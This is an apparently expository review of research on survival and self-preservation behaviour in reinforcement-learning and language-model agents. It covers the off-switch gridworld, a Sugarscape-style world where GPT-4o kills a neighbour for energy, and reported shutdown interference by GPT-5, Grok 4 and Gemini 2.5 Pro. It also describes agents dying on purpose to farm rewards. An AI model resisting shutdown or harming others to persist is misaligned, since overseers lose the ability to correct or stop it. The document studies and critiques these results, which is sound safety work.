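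Suppose the secret room would give Alice a reward of 2 per step, worth 200 in total, and staying where she is would give her a total of 100. She will make at most one attempt. If death comes with an end-of-episode signal, the attempt is worthwhile only if her chance of dying is below 50%. If she would restart 100 steps away, it is worthwhile if her chance of dying is below about 61%. If she would reappear on the spot, any chance of success makes it worthwhile.

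Experiments in Montezuma's Revenge fit this reasoning. Agents that received only the curiosity reward found more rooms when the game-over signal did not cut off their expected future rewards. One agent trained without the signal, using a discount factor of 0.999, found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms.

If the agent also collects points, ignoring game over could teach it to pick up a reward near the start, die on purpose, and pick it up again. If each round takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 1, repeating it forever is worth about 4.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. A single reward of 1 that is 200 steps further into the game is worth about 0.13. Burda and colleagues avoided this problem by training the agent to estimate two returns separately and then adding them. Game over cut off the return from points but not the one from curiosity. This helped agents find more rooms than cutting off both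 did, although their average scores were similar.

The curiosity reward at the edge of the known area fades in practice, although the calculation in the table assumes it doesn't. Once nothing nearby is new to the agent, it may do best by dying. Suppose an unexplored corridor is 100 steps from the agent but only 20 steps from the start of the game. Walking there is worth 36.6, while dying and starting again is worth 81.8, because the restart puts the agent 80 steps closer.

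The argument also assumes that the start of the game is familiar. In Crafter, each episode has a new map, so an agent rewarded for new views would find some immediately after dying. If the reward depended on items instead, death would set the agent back, because it would lose its tools and have to collect the materials again. With a bonus like E3B, which measures novelty within one episode, even familiar kinds of terrain would count as new after each restart. So the caution of curious agents in Atari games may not carry over to open-ended sandboxes.

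### Dancing with skulls

Curiosity can also draw an agent towards danger. Burda and colleagues describe this in a passage titled "Dancing with skulls". After collecting all the points they knew how to get reliably in Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with random network distillation often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The agents behaved similarly in Pitfall!.

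They suggest that it "might be related to" how rare dangerous situations are in the agent's experience. Such situations are hard to reach and survive, so the predictor network has seen few examples and makes larger errors on them. A record of one episode partly supports this. The curiosity reward rose sharply when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it passed an obstacle or picked up an object.

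The paper reports this from observing trained agents but does not test the explanation. The way the two returns were combined may also have contributed. Once an agent has collected the points it can get, it loses few further points at game over, and its expected curiosity rewards continue after the restart. One could test this by training the same agent with both returns cut off at game over and counting how often it approaches the skull. Making skulls common in safe places would test whether rarity is the cause.

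The agents were also quite good at staying alive while repeatedly jumping over a skull, which requires good timing. Counting only deaths might make such an agent look cautious, even though it would look reckless if we measured how close it came to danger.

### Discoveries per death

Mantiuk and colleagues measured both exploration and deaths in their grid world of lava and slippery ice. The agent starts in the upper right corner and has to pass through a gap between walls and lava to leave that corner. It can reach a larger area at the bottom right by a short route across the ice or a longer, more reliable one. Falling into lava ends the episode.

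In the first test, agents ran on a simple map for five rounds of 10,000 steps each. The information-gain agent discovered the most but often died, because the ice it kept returning to sometimes carried it into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed at its starting position and never died.

Adding the two rewards worked better. The agent explored most of the world, made more discoveries per death, and became more careful without a separate penalty for dying. Moving forward, turning left and turning right lead to three different outcomes on solid ground, so empowerment there is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. On ice that moves the agent at random whatever it does, empowerment is close to zero. The combined reward therefore favours places that the agent can control but does not yet know well, which keeps it away from the ice and so from much of the danger of the lava.

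Seeking empowerment keeps an agent away from danger only if the dangerous places are also the ones where it has little control. A firm path along the edge of a cliff gives an agent plenty of control until it steps off. If the agent calculates empowerment only one step ahead, the edge looks little different from other firm ground until the last square.

Discoveries per death is a useful but incomplete measure. An agent that finds 10 places and dies once gets the same ratio as one that finds 1,000 places and dies 100 times. For an agent that never dies, the ratio is undefined, however little it explores. The numbers of discoveries and deaths need to appear alongside the ratio.

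Combining the two rewards helped less in a second agent, based on Dreamer, which learns its own representation of the world from images. Mantiuk and colleagues compared its discoveries and deaths after a million steps. With empowerment alone, the agent explored the whole room where it started but could not get through the gap. The combination may have helped less because this agent learned what counts as a state while it explored, making its estimates of both information and control less reliable. It also used simpler approximations of the two rewards, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

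In another set of grid worlds, Mantiuk and colleagues varied danger and randomness separately. When nothing moved at random, agents with an empowerment reward tended to settle far from walls and lava or near their starting point. When obstacles moved at random, the agents kept moving, because standing still could leave them with fewer options. The researchers acknowledge that their simple grids leave out the difficulties of open-ended worlds.

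### Exploring without a restart

All these agents could make fatal mistakes and go on learning. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens without this assumption. Their agent must be able to learn any world that a computer could simulate, and it never restarts. It is "asymptotically optimal" if its performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up.

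Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. The agent cannot rule out that an action it has neglected will become valuable under some rare condition.
2. To be sure of finding out, it has to keep trying everything, without ever stopping for good.
3. If there are endless opportunities for an action to destroy it, and the chance of destruction never falls below some fixed level, one of those attempts will eventually succeed.
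4. The only alternative is that the opportunities run out, so that the agent can no longer destroy itself even if it tries. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because for an advanced agent in the real world it would mean a huge loss of ability.

An agent that runs 500 dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, has about a 0.7% chance of surviving them all. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot get nearly maximal rewards forever, because if it could, it would be able to stop exploring. A destroyed agent counts as optimal by this definition, because nothing it could do would be better.

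The theorem covers what happens eventually, but not how soon. A real agent could also give up the guarantee of optimality and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. It hands over control more often when it expects to gain more information. Over time, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. However, the mentor has to know which experiments are safe, so some of the difficult exploration has already been done.

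Without restarts, an agent also cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues showed that a theoretical agent called AIXI, which learns how its world works by updating probabilities, becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. For example, an agent might start out believing that a type of mushroom is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 10% chance of killing it at each meal. After surviving 20 meals, it would put the probability of the dangerous type at about 11%. It never gets evidence that the mushrooms are dangerous, because only a fatal meal would provide it.

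Nearly the reverse happens in an Atari game or Crafter, where an agent can learn about lava by falling into it thousands of times. Survival behaviour learned that way is evidence that the agent can learn from repeated deaths, but not that it would be careful the first time it met something deadly.

### Avoiding surprise

The rewards discussed so far produce survival behaviour only as a side effect. *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, comes closer to making it the aim. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for being in states like those it has already visited in the current episode:

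r(t) = ln p(s(t))

Here p is a probability distribution fitted to the earlier states. This reward is almost the opposite of a curiosity reward. It is based on the idea that living things keep themselves in a narrow range of conditions while the world around them changes, for example by building shelters against the weather.

In Tetris, the distribution gives each square of the board a probability of containing a block. If a square has been full 10% of the time, the agent's reward for finding it full is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and its reward for finding it empty is ln 0.9, or about −0.1. An agent that has mostly seen low stacks therefore gets more reward for keeping them low. Berseth and colleagues tested this on a small board, 4 squares wide and 10 high, with three-square pieces. Their agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped dying, matching an agent trained with a penalty for losing.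 Agents trained with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or random network distillation got worse with training, because they made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows.

Other tests gave similar results. In two VizDoom scenarios, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, whereas agents seeking novelty learned to jump off. Berseth and colleagues averaged the Tetris and VizDoom results over six seeds and the humanoid results over twelve.

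An agent that learns to avoid surprise does not necessarily learn to avoid death. An appendix reports that in VizDoom the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because this returned them to a familiar starting state. To stop this, the researchers used fixed-length episodes and switched on "god mode", in which the player cannot die. In Tetris, agents quickly piled pieces into a single tower and lost, so the researchers made the board clear after a loss without ending the episode or resetting its record of past states.

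The familiar start thus gave these agents a reason to die, whereas it gave the curious agents in Burda's study a reason to stay alive. The sign of the reward may also have mattered in Tetris. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an end-of-episode signal would have made a short game look better than a long one, as with the reward of −1 per step.

The agents learned some behaviour without the changes to the rules. When Berseth and colleagues stopped ending episodes after a fall, the humanoid still learned to fall less often at the cliff and on a pedestal where objects hit it, but it had trouble learning on a moving treadmill. In VizDoom, the evidence for survival behaviour is weaker than it appears, because the agent that learned to dodge fireballs could not die from them in training.

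Results also depend on how much the world changes by itself. In a quiet world, an agent can avoid surprise by doing very little. Berseth and colleagues measured how varied the states were under random play, novelty seeking and surprise minimisation. Most of the Atari games they examined lacked the constant disruption that suits their surprise-minimising method, so they expected it to do poorly on most Atari games. A curious agent has the opposite problem, because in a world full of disruption it can get plenty of novelty by watching.

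Rewards for minimising surprise and for exploring can work together. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent that only minimised surprise did not explore enough to find the safe room. With an added visit-count bonus, it learned to search for the doors, whose positions changed each episode. The agent met more surprise while searching but much less once it was inside the room.

### Keeping a body in range

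Homeostatic reinforcement learning specifies what the agent should keep stable. Homeostasis is the process by which an animal keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each bodily variable h an ideal value h\*, called its setpoint. The agent's "drive" D measures how far its body is from the setpoints, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

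D(H) = (Σ |h\* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r(t) = D(H(t)) − D(H(t+1))

The sum covers all the bodily variables, and n and m set how strongly large deviations count. Suppose energy is the only variable, its setpoint is 10, and n and m are both 1. If energy is at 4, a meal that adds 3 reduces the drive from 6 to 3 and gives a reward of 3. If energy is at 9, the same meal raises it to 12, so the drive goes from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the same meal gives a larger reward to a hungrier agent, with 27 for going from 4 to 7 and 9 for going from 7 to 10.

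Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if the agent discounts future rewards, the policy that earns the most reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations. The result requires discounting. Without it, an agent that goes straight from a drive of 6 to 0 earns a total reward of 6, and one that first lets its drive rise to 9 earns the same total (−3, then 9). With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth only 5.1, so the agent has a reason to recover quickly.

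The reward can also teach an agent to act before anything has gone wrong. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, as if their bodies had been preparing for the drop. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with simulated agents that learned to start warming up at the cue.

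Homeostatic drive is closely linked to surprise minimisation, because it can be read as the surprise of finding the body in a given state, −ln p(H). In *SMiRL*, the agent learns these probabilities from its recent experience, so a long period of poor health could come to seem normal, whereas homeostatic setpoints stay fixed at the values the designer chose.

Even so, this reward does not guarantee that an agent will avoid death. When an agent's body is exactly at its setpoints, its drive can only rise. The agent regains the lost reward when it recovers, but that reward comes later and is discounted. A deficit of 1 followed by a meal one step later gives −1 + 0.99 = −0.01. If an end-of-episode signal gives death a value of zero, a death right after a meal that doesn't raise the drive is slightly better than living on. Starvation is still penalized, because the drive rises as the agent starves,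 but a sudden fall into lava may not be. The designer can fix this by counting a dead body as far from its setpoints. If death sets energy to 0, the agent in the example loses 10.

Later models put more pressure on an agent to maintain its body. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), the internal state keeps changing, so the agent has to keep acting to stay near its setpoints. In simulations, it learned behaviour that helped it survive. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives agents a "vulnerable" body, meaning that poor health makes it harder for them to look after themselves. A small deficit can then grow into a large one, which gives an agent a reason to act early.

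Most of these models treat bodily stability as the agent's whole task. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) considers agents that also have other work to do. It proposes a penalty when variables such as energy, heat or mechanical strain leave their preferred range, and suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for a serious internal failure. Subtracting the penalty from the task reward would not be enough, since a task reward of 11 would still outweigh a penalty of 10. The designer would need a fixed limit that no reward can override. An agent that obeyed such a limit would sometimes abandon its task to protect itself. This would count as self-preservation, but it would come directly from the designer's priorities.

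## Testing whether agents protect themselves from being ended

The agents in the last section stayed alive because of their rewards or what happened when they restarted. Nobody in those worlds was trying to switch them off, so they could show survival behaviour but not shutdown avoidance.

### The off-switch world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid puzzles that each isolate one safety problem. In the off-switch world, the agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal. Its path goes through a narrow corridor, where one tile has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends. The freeze represents having to stop to avoid colliding with warehouse workers, although no workers appear in the world. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the tile, but reaching it makes the walk longer.

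Every step costs 1 point and the goal is worth 50. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, counts 8 steps for the short route and 12 for the route over the button, so they pay 42 and 38 if the agent reaches the goal. If an interrupted run is worth x, pressing the button pays when

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × x < 38

which means x < 34. In the original world, a frozen agent keeps losing a point per step until step 100, so x is −100 and the button is clearly the better choice. The table shows how the choice changes with x.

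| Value of an interrupted run | Expected return, short route | Return, button route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 (original rules) | −29 | 38 | Button |
| −50 (if runs end after 50 steps) | −4 | 38 | Button |
| 0 | 21 | 38 | Button |
| 34 | 38 | 38 | Equal |
| 42 | 42 | 38 | Short route |
| 60 | 51 | 38 | Short route |

Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. Rewarding the agent for interrupted runs would achieve this only if the reward were exactly right. With a reward of 60, the agent would score higher when interrupted than when not, so it would have a reason to seek interruption. With a reward of 36, it would not press this button, which adds four steps to the walk, but it would press one that added only a single step. An agent that doesn't press the button may therefore still prefer not to be interrupted, but too weakly to take the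 four extra steps.

Leike and colleagues judged the agents by a score the agents never saw. It equals the ordinary reward but counts only uninterrupted runs, so the short route gets 42 and the button route 38. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is imperfect and can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

Pressing the button is shutdown avoidance, but it isn't self-preservation in the sense used here, because that requires an action to worsen task performance or harm others. Pressing the button helps the agent complete its task, and it harms others only in the story about the workers, whom the agent has no information about.

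### Two algorithms, two answers

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms in this world, each for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm used in some of the Atari experiments, learned to press the button. Rainbow, the improved version of DQN, ignored the interruptions and took the short route.

Both algorithms had the same reward, so the difference comes from how they learn. A2C is on-policy, meaning it estimates how well its current behaviour turns out. Half of its walks through the corridor ended in a freeze, so pressing the button looked better than risking another freeze. Rainbow, as set up here, is off-policy, meaning it estimates how good each action would be if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards.

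Even so, Rainbow's indifference depended on which action it recorded when it was interrupted. When the agent tries to go left from the freezing tile, the interruption replaces its move with "up", which leaves it where it is. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded "up", the action actually taken. Rainbow then learned from the interrupted runs only that going up wastes a step, and it learned the value of going left from the uninterrupted runs. If it had recorded "left", going left would have seemed to fail half the time, and pressing the button would probably have seemed worthwhile.

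Another world from the same paper shows that this indifference, which makes an agent easy to interrupt, can also make it fail to account for losing control of its own actions. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards most of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the situation after drinking as if it would then take the best route to the gold, even though it could no longer follow that route reliably. When the researchers switched Rainbow to an on-policy update rule called Sarsa, it learned to walk around the flask.

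### Language models in the same world

Two papers from 2026 put language models in the off-switch world. Unlike A2C and Rainbow, these models had no training there.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on a text version of the grid, with 100 runs per model and a limit of 50 steps. The prompt showed the grid as letters and symbols and listed the four possible moves. The researchers didn't explain the tiles, the goal or the rewards, to avoid giving away the safe behaviour. The last two rows of the table show calculated results for agents that always follow one route.

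| Agent | Hidden score | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 | −46.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 | −33.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 | −1.6 |
| Always takes the short route | 42 | −4 |
| Always takes the button route | 38 | 38 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost exactly like an agent that always takes the short route, which is the behaviour the designers wanted. But Çağatan and Zhao found from its reasoning that it had mistaken the freezing tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, got stuck, and concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The model didn't know it was being interrupted, so it can't have accepted the interruption.

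The low scores of the two GPT models aren't evidence of shutdown avoidance either. An agent that reliably used the button would earn a reward of 38, but these models often failed to reach the goal. With two of the five seeds, GPT-4.1-mini scored −50 in every run, the score for losing a point per step until time runs out.

Gallego gave the models more information, explaining the layout and how the actions worked without mentioning safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then took the 12-step route over the button, whether it was only told to be efficient, was told to reason step by step, or was allowed to revise its strategy after seeing its rewards. Gemini 3 Flash had mixed results. Its figures are especially uncertain because there were only three seeds with three runs per round, and many runs ended in an interruption.

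In Gallego's main experiment, the model also received a warning whenever it stepped on the button, which said that the action was dangerous but not why. After each round, the model wrote new rules for itself. Claude switched to the short route and wrote that cell B, the button, was "a dangerous hazard" and that the freezing tile was safe. Claude learned to keep off a particular tile, but nothing in its rule is about letting people interrupt it. Gallego presents rules like these as correct safety reasoning, or the "right behavior for the right reasons", which seems too generous here. One could test whether Claude learned anything broader by giving it a new map on which something other than the button disables the interruption.

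Gallego also wrote a version of the problem without a grid, in which the agent has to release software. A code review, which the agent can skip, has a 50% chance of halting the release. With a fixed prompt and no warnings, both models typically skipped the review in all five runs. The review could halt only the release, not the agent, so skipping it cannot be self-preservation. The models may have been trying to finish the task, which would also explain why Claude pressed the button.

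Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models by reinforcement learning, though not in the off-switch world. One of their training worlds was an island where stepping into the water ended the episode. Most of these models learned to walk into the water, which they wrongly treated as the goal. Each step earned a reward of −1, as in the last section's example, so ending the episode quickly scored better than a long search that failed. Only one run of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, came close to the maximum score.

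### A world with hunger and neighbours

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a much freer world than the off-switch world, which offers only one, obvious temptation. It is modelled on the well-known Sugarscape simulation. Language model agents live on a 30 by 30 grid and die if they run out of energy. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and a piece of food gives 50. Agents can send each other messages, share energy, and reproduce, which uses 150 units. They can also kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but gives the agents no goal and no instruction to survive.

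In one early experiment, agents running on GPT-4o-mini had plenty of food and could not attack or share. They reproduced, and the population grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this points to an "intrinsic" reproductive drive. But the prompt allows only six actions at each step, including "reproduce". Once it had enough energy, an agent choosing at random would reproduce within about six steps on average. Most of the agents did reproduce soon after reaching 150 units of energy, so a comparison with random choice would have been useful. Reproducing also uses up energy that the agent could have lived on, so it is a questionable sign of self-preservation.

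In a test of extreme scarcity, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stays still can last about 20 steps, and killing the other agent immediately would give it roughly 20 more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

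Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped to 0%. (The paper's text describes the pattern for Gemini 2.5 Flash the other way round, but its table gives these figures.)

In a further test, the agents had to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version and led through poison in the other, where the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon". When the route was lethal, four models went for the treasure in only 33.3% of trials, while three others still did so every time.

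### How many trials?

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but it was probably six per model and condition, because all the percentages are multiples of one sixth. The reported spreads are also consistent with six trials. For example, under the game prompt, GPT-4.1-mini shared energy in 16.7% of trials, with an average of 2.83 shares and a standard deviation of 6.94. One trial with 17 shares and five with none would give exactly these figures.

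The table converts the percentages into trials out of six.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for treasure, safe route | Went for treasure, lethal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
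| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

With six trials, even large differences are uncertain. If the game sentence had no effect on GPT-4o, a gap at least as big as the one between 5 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 would still occur about 8% of the time. A model that never attacked in six trials could have a true attack rate of over 40%. The treasure result is firmer, because three models each went for the treasure in all six trials when the route was safe and in only two when there was poison. GPT-4o-mini went for it in only three trials when the route was safe, and the poison changed that count by one.

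The figures also don't support the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the lethal route, the models that the paper calls larger went ahead most often. All eight models date from late 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### What the freer world adds

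In this world, an agent can protect itself in ways nobody asked it to, such as hoarding food, fleeing, begging for help or killing. A researcher can see which it chooses and what it gives up to do so. In the off-switch world, an agent can show its preference only by pressing the button or leaving it alone.

When other agents are present, researchers can also measure harm. GPT-4o kept itself alive by killing its neighbour for energy, which counts as self-preservation as defined here, whatever caused the behaviour. *Survival Games* describes a similar world, where agents compete or cooperate for food and may deceive or steal from each other.

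But this freedom makes the causes of behavior harder to find. Leike and colleagues could fully explain A2C's button-pressing because they had set the reward and watched the agent learn from it. The models in Masumori and Ikegami's world were not trained in it and received no reward. Their behavior came from their earlier training and the prompt, which could have produced it in several ways.

### Values, stories, wording or planning

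Masumori and Ikegami argue that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, and that models absorb it when they learn to predict text. They call the result "genuine survival instincts", though they also say it is unclear whether the behaviour reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

Only GPT-4o clearly behaved in both tests as a model with a general drive to survive would. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of the scarcity trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away when it was starving but usually refused to enter the poison. A drive to survive could still exist but be outweighed by other habits, such as following instructions or being kind. In that case, the tests measure the balance between the drive and those habits, and an attack rate doesn't show how strong the drive is.

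The paper's claim is also hard to disprove because nearly any active behaviour in this world would count as survival behaviour. The paper includes killing for energy, giving energy away, and having offspring, on the grounds that animals do all of them.

A model could also be imitating stories. The prompt lists each agent's parent, its descendants, who has attacked it, and its age in "steps survived", then asks the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". A model that is good at continuing text might well respond as a desperate character would. In one trial, an agent wrote that it had to act "to preserve my existence" and then attacked. That may be why it attacked, or it may just be what a character in that position would say. To check, researchers could keep the rules the same but describe the agent as a counter that leaves the board when its number reaches zero.

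Both readings could explain the effect of the game sentence. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o attacked less because it no longer took the threat seriously, which would mean it had taken it seriously before. That is possible, since even a person who badly wants to live doesn't mind dying in a game. But the sentence may instead have suggested a friendlier kind of story. GPT-4o-mini, which had never attacked anyone, went from never sharing energy to sharing it in half of the trials under the game prompt. Masumori and Ikegami also report that in preliminary experiments, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" made little difference, but they give no figures.

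Finally, agents may avoid the poison because dying would stop them from completing the task. In the prompt for the lethal route, the agent is told that it will die soon after touching the poison, but not whether it can reach the treasure first. Models that always went ahead made an average of 6.7 units of progress, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. If so, an agent that refused to enter the poison lost nothing, because it would have failed the task either way. The paper counts entering the poison as compliance, but a careful assistant might reasonably have stopped and pointed out the problem.

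A clearer test would let the agent reach the treasure before the poison killed it. Staying out of the poison would then mean failing the task. In another version, the poison could destroy a replaceable cart that the agent needs for the trip, with everything else unchanged. If the agent protected the cart as carefully as it protected itself, planning would be enough to explain its self-protection.

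In some work, the cause of self-preserving behaviour is clear because the designers chose it. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) uses survival as a selection rule. Its system repeatedly retrains a language model on its own attempts at a task, keeping only those that gained the resources its records need to last. This could well strengthen behaviour that helps a system persist. However, the prompt also states the goal, so the results are not evidence that models pursue survival without being told to.

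### Unclear instructions

A similar dispute concerns tests in which language models face an actual shutdown. In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a shutdown while working through a series of simple maths problems. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the problems, which it treated as its main job. The original instructions asked the model to complete its task and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that the shutdown did, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stopped resisting it.

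They also removed the conflict by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to shut down immediately, and it always complied. This result is more informative because a model trying to stay on should have resisted here too, even though shutting down no longer kept it from finishing its work.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade published a larger set of experiments later that year, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They found that several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with their shutdown even when explicitly told not to. The rate of interference was as high as 97% in some conditions. It depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt told the model to allow shutdown, and on whether the prompt brought up self-preservation. Oddly, models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt,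 the part of the input that is supposed to carry the most authority.

So ambiguity explains some of the resistance but probably not all of it. The remaining cases are a problem for anyone who needs to switch a model off, but they don't prove that the model wants to keep running. Training that rewards models for completing tasks could make them continue despite a clear instruction to stop. Mentioning self-preservation affected the rate of resistance, which could mean that the models have some motive to preserve themselves, or that the wording evoked a familiar story about machines that resist being shut down.

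Masumori and Ikegami's treasure test has the same weakness as the original shutdown test. The prompt contains a task and a warning about death, but no instruction on whether finishing the task matters more than surviving. Researchers could easily test how much of the refusal comes from this ambiguity by telling the agent that the treasure is worth dying for. The scarcity test needs a different change because its agents had no task. Giving them a task that requires both to survive would show whether GPT-4o still attacks when killing its neighbour means failing.

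## Measuring behaviour when the world keeps no score

Masumori and Ikegami could report attack rates because they had decided in advance that attacks mattered. An open-ended sandbox has no built-in score, so researchers must always decide which behaviours matter, and their decision can change which agent looks more curious or more careful.

### Counting achievements

For each of Crafter's 22 achievements, Hafner calculates a success rate, which is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent reached the achievement at least once. He then combines the 22 rates into one score:

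S = exp[(1/22) · Σ ln(1 + s)] − 1

Here s is the success rate for one achievement, in percent, and the sum covers all 22. The result is close to a geometric mean, but adding 1 to each rate prevents a single zero rate from making the whole score zero.

Suppose one agent always reaches 11 of the achievements and never reaches the other 11. Its average success rate is 50%, but its score is √101 − 1, or about 9%. Another agent that reaches all 22 in half of its episodes has the same average but a score of 50%.

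The formula heavily weights rare successes. If an agent that never collected diamonds starts to collect one in 1% of episodes, its score rises as much as if it had gone from 49.5% to 100% on an easier achievement. Hafner intended something like this, because finding a diamond at all is a sign of broad exploration, while collecting wood slightly more often is not.

Their weight depends on the added 1. If success rates ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the same formula would give the first agent 41% instead of 9%, while the second would still get 50%. So the large gap comes partly from the choice of units.

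Hafner also reports the average reward per episode, which ranks some agents differently. The table includes a random agent, five human experts, and agents trained for a million steps with ten seeds each.

| Player | Score | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Random network distillation, no extrinsic reward | 2.0% | 0.7 |
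| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 |

PPO has a higher score than Rainbow but a lower reward, though the gap in reward is smaller than the variation between seeds. The curious agent in the fourth row also has a higher score than random play but a lower reward. The two measures rank agents differently partly because the score covers all of training, while the average reward covers only the last 100,000 steps. An agent that tries something early in training and then stops still gets credit for it in the score. Hafner considers this an advantage when judging agents without extrinsic reward.

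A high success rate is not always a sign of skill. An agent gets the "Wake Up" achievement for waking safely after sleeping, and the random agent earned it in 93.6% of episodes, compared with 73% for the human experts and 7.8% for the curious agent. It therefore helps to know how often random actions would earn the same achievement.

Achievements are a poor measure of survival behaviour. Each one counts once per episode, so an agent that takes one drink and dies gets the same credit for drinking as one that keeps itself alive for 10,000 steps. Living longer helps indirectly by leaving more time to reach other achievements, so an agent with a high score may have explored better or just lived longer. Researchers could separate the two by counting only what each agent achieves in its first few hundred steps.

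Hafner's formula is still in use. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of tools for building Crafter agents, reports both the score and the total reward. But *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which tests language models on six games, uses the plain percentage of achievements reached. By that measure, the two agents in the example would tie at 50%.

### Progress towards winning

NetHack has a score, but Paglieri and colleagues did not use it, because winning players finish with from a few hundred thousand to several million points. They instead estimated progress from records of human games. For each level of the dungeon, they calculated how likely human players who got that far were to win the game. They did the same for experience levels, which the hero gains mainly by killing monsters. An agent's progress is the higher of the two figures, with 0% for the starting level and 100% for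 winning.

Suppose 3% of the people who reach a certain dungeon level go on to win, and 2% of those who reach a certain experience level do. An agent that reaches both scores 3%, but its own chance of winning may be lower. People who get deep into the dungeon have usually collected good equipment and know how to use it, whereas an agent can run down the stairs with neither and die on arrival. It still gets the same score, because only the highest level counts.

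Taking the higher figure can also hide how an agent made its progress. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested language models that chose individual game commands and models that could call ready-made routines, such as one for exploring. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B with individual commands made 1.54% progress and reached dungeon level 1.46 on average. The same model with routines and no extra training made 1.59% progress but reached level 2.48. The first version probably made up the difference by gaining experience near the top of the dungeon. The progress figures therefore hide an average difference of about one dungeon level, which matters to anyone studying exploration.

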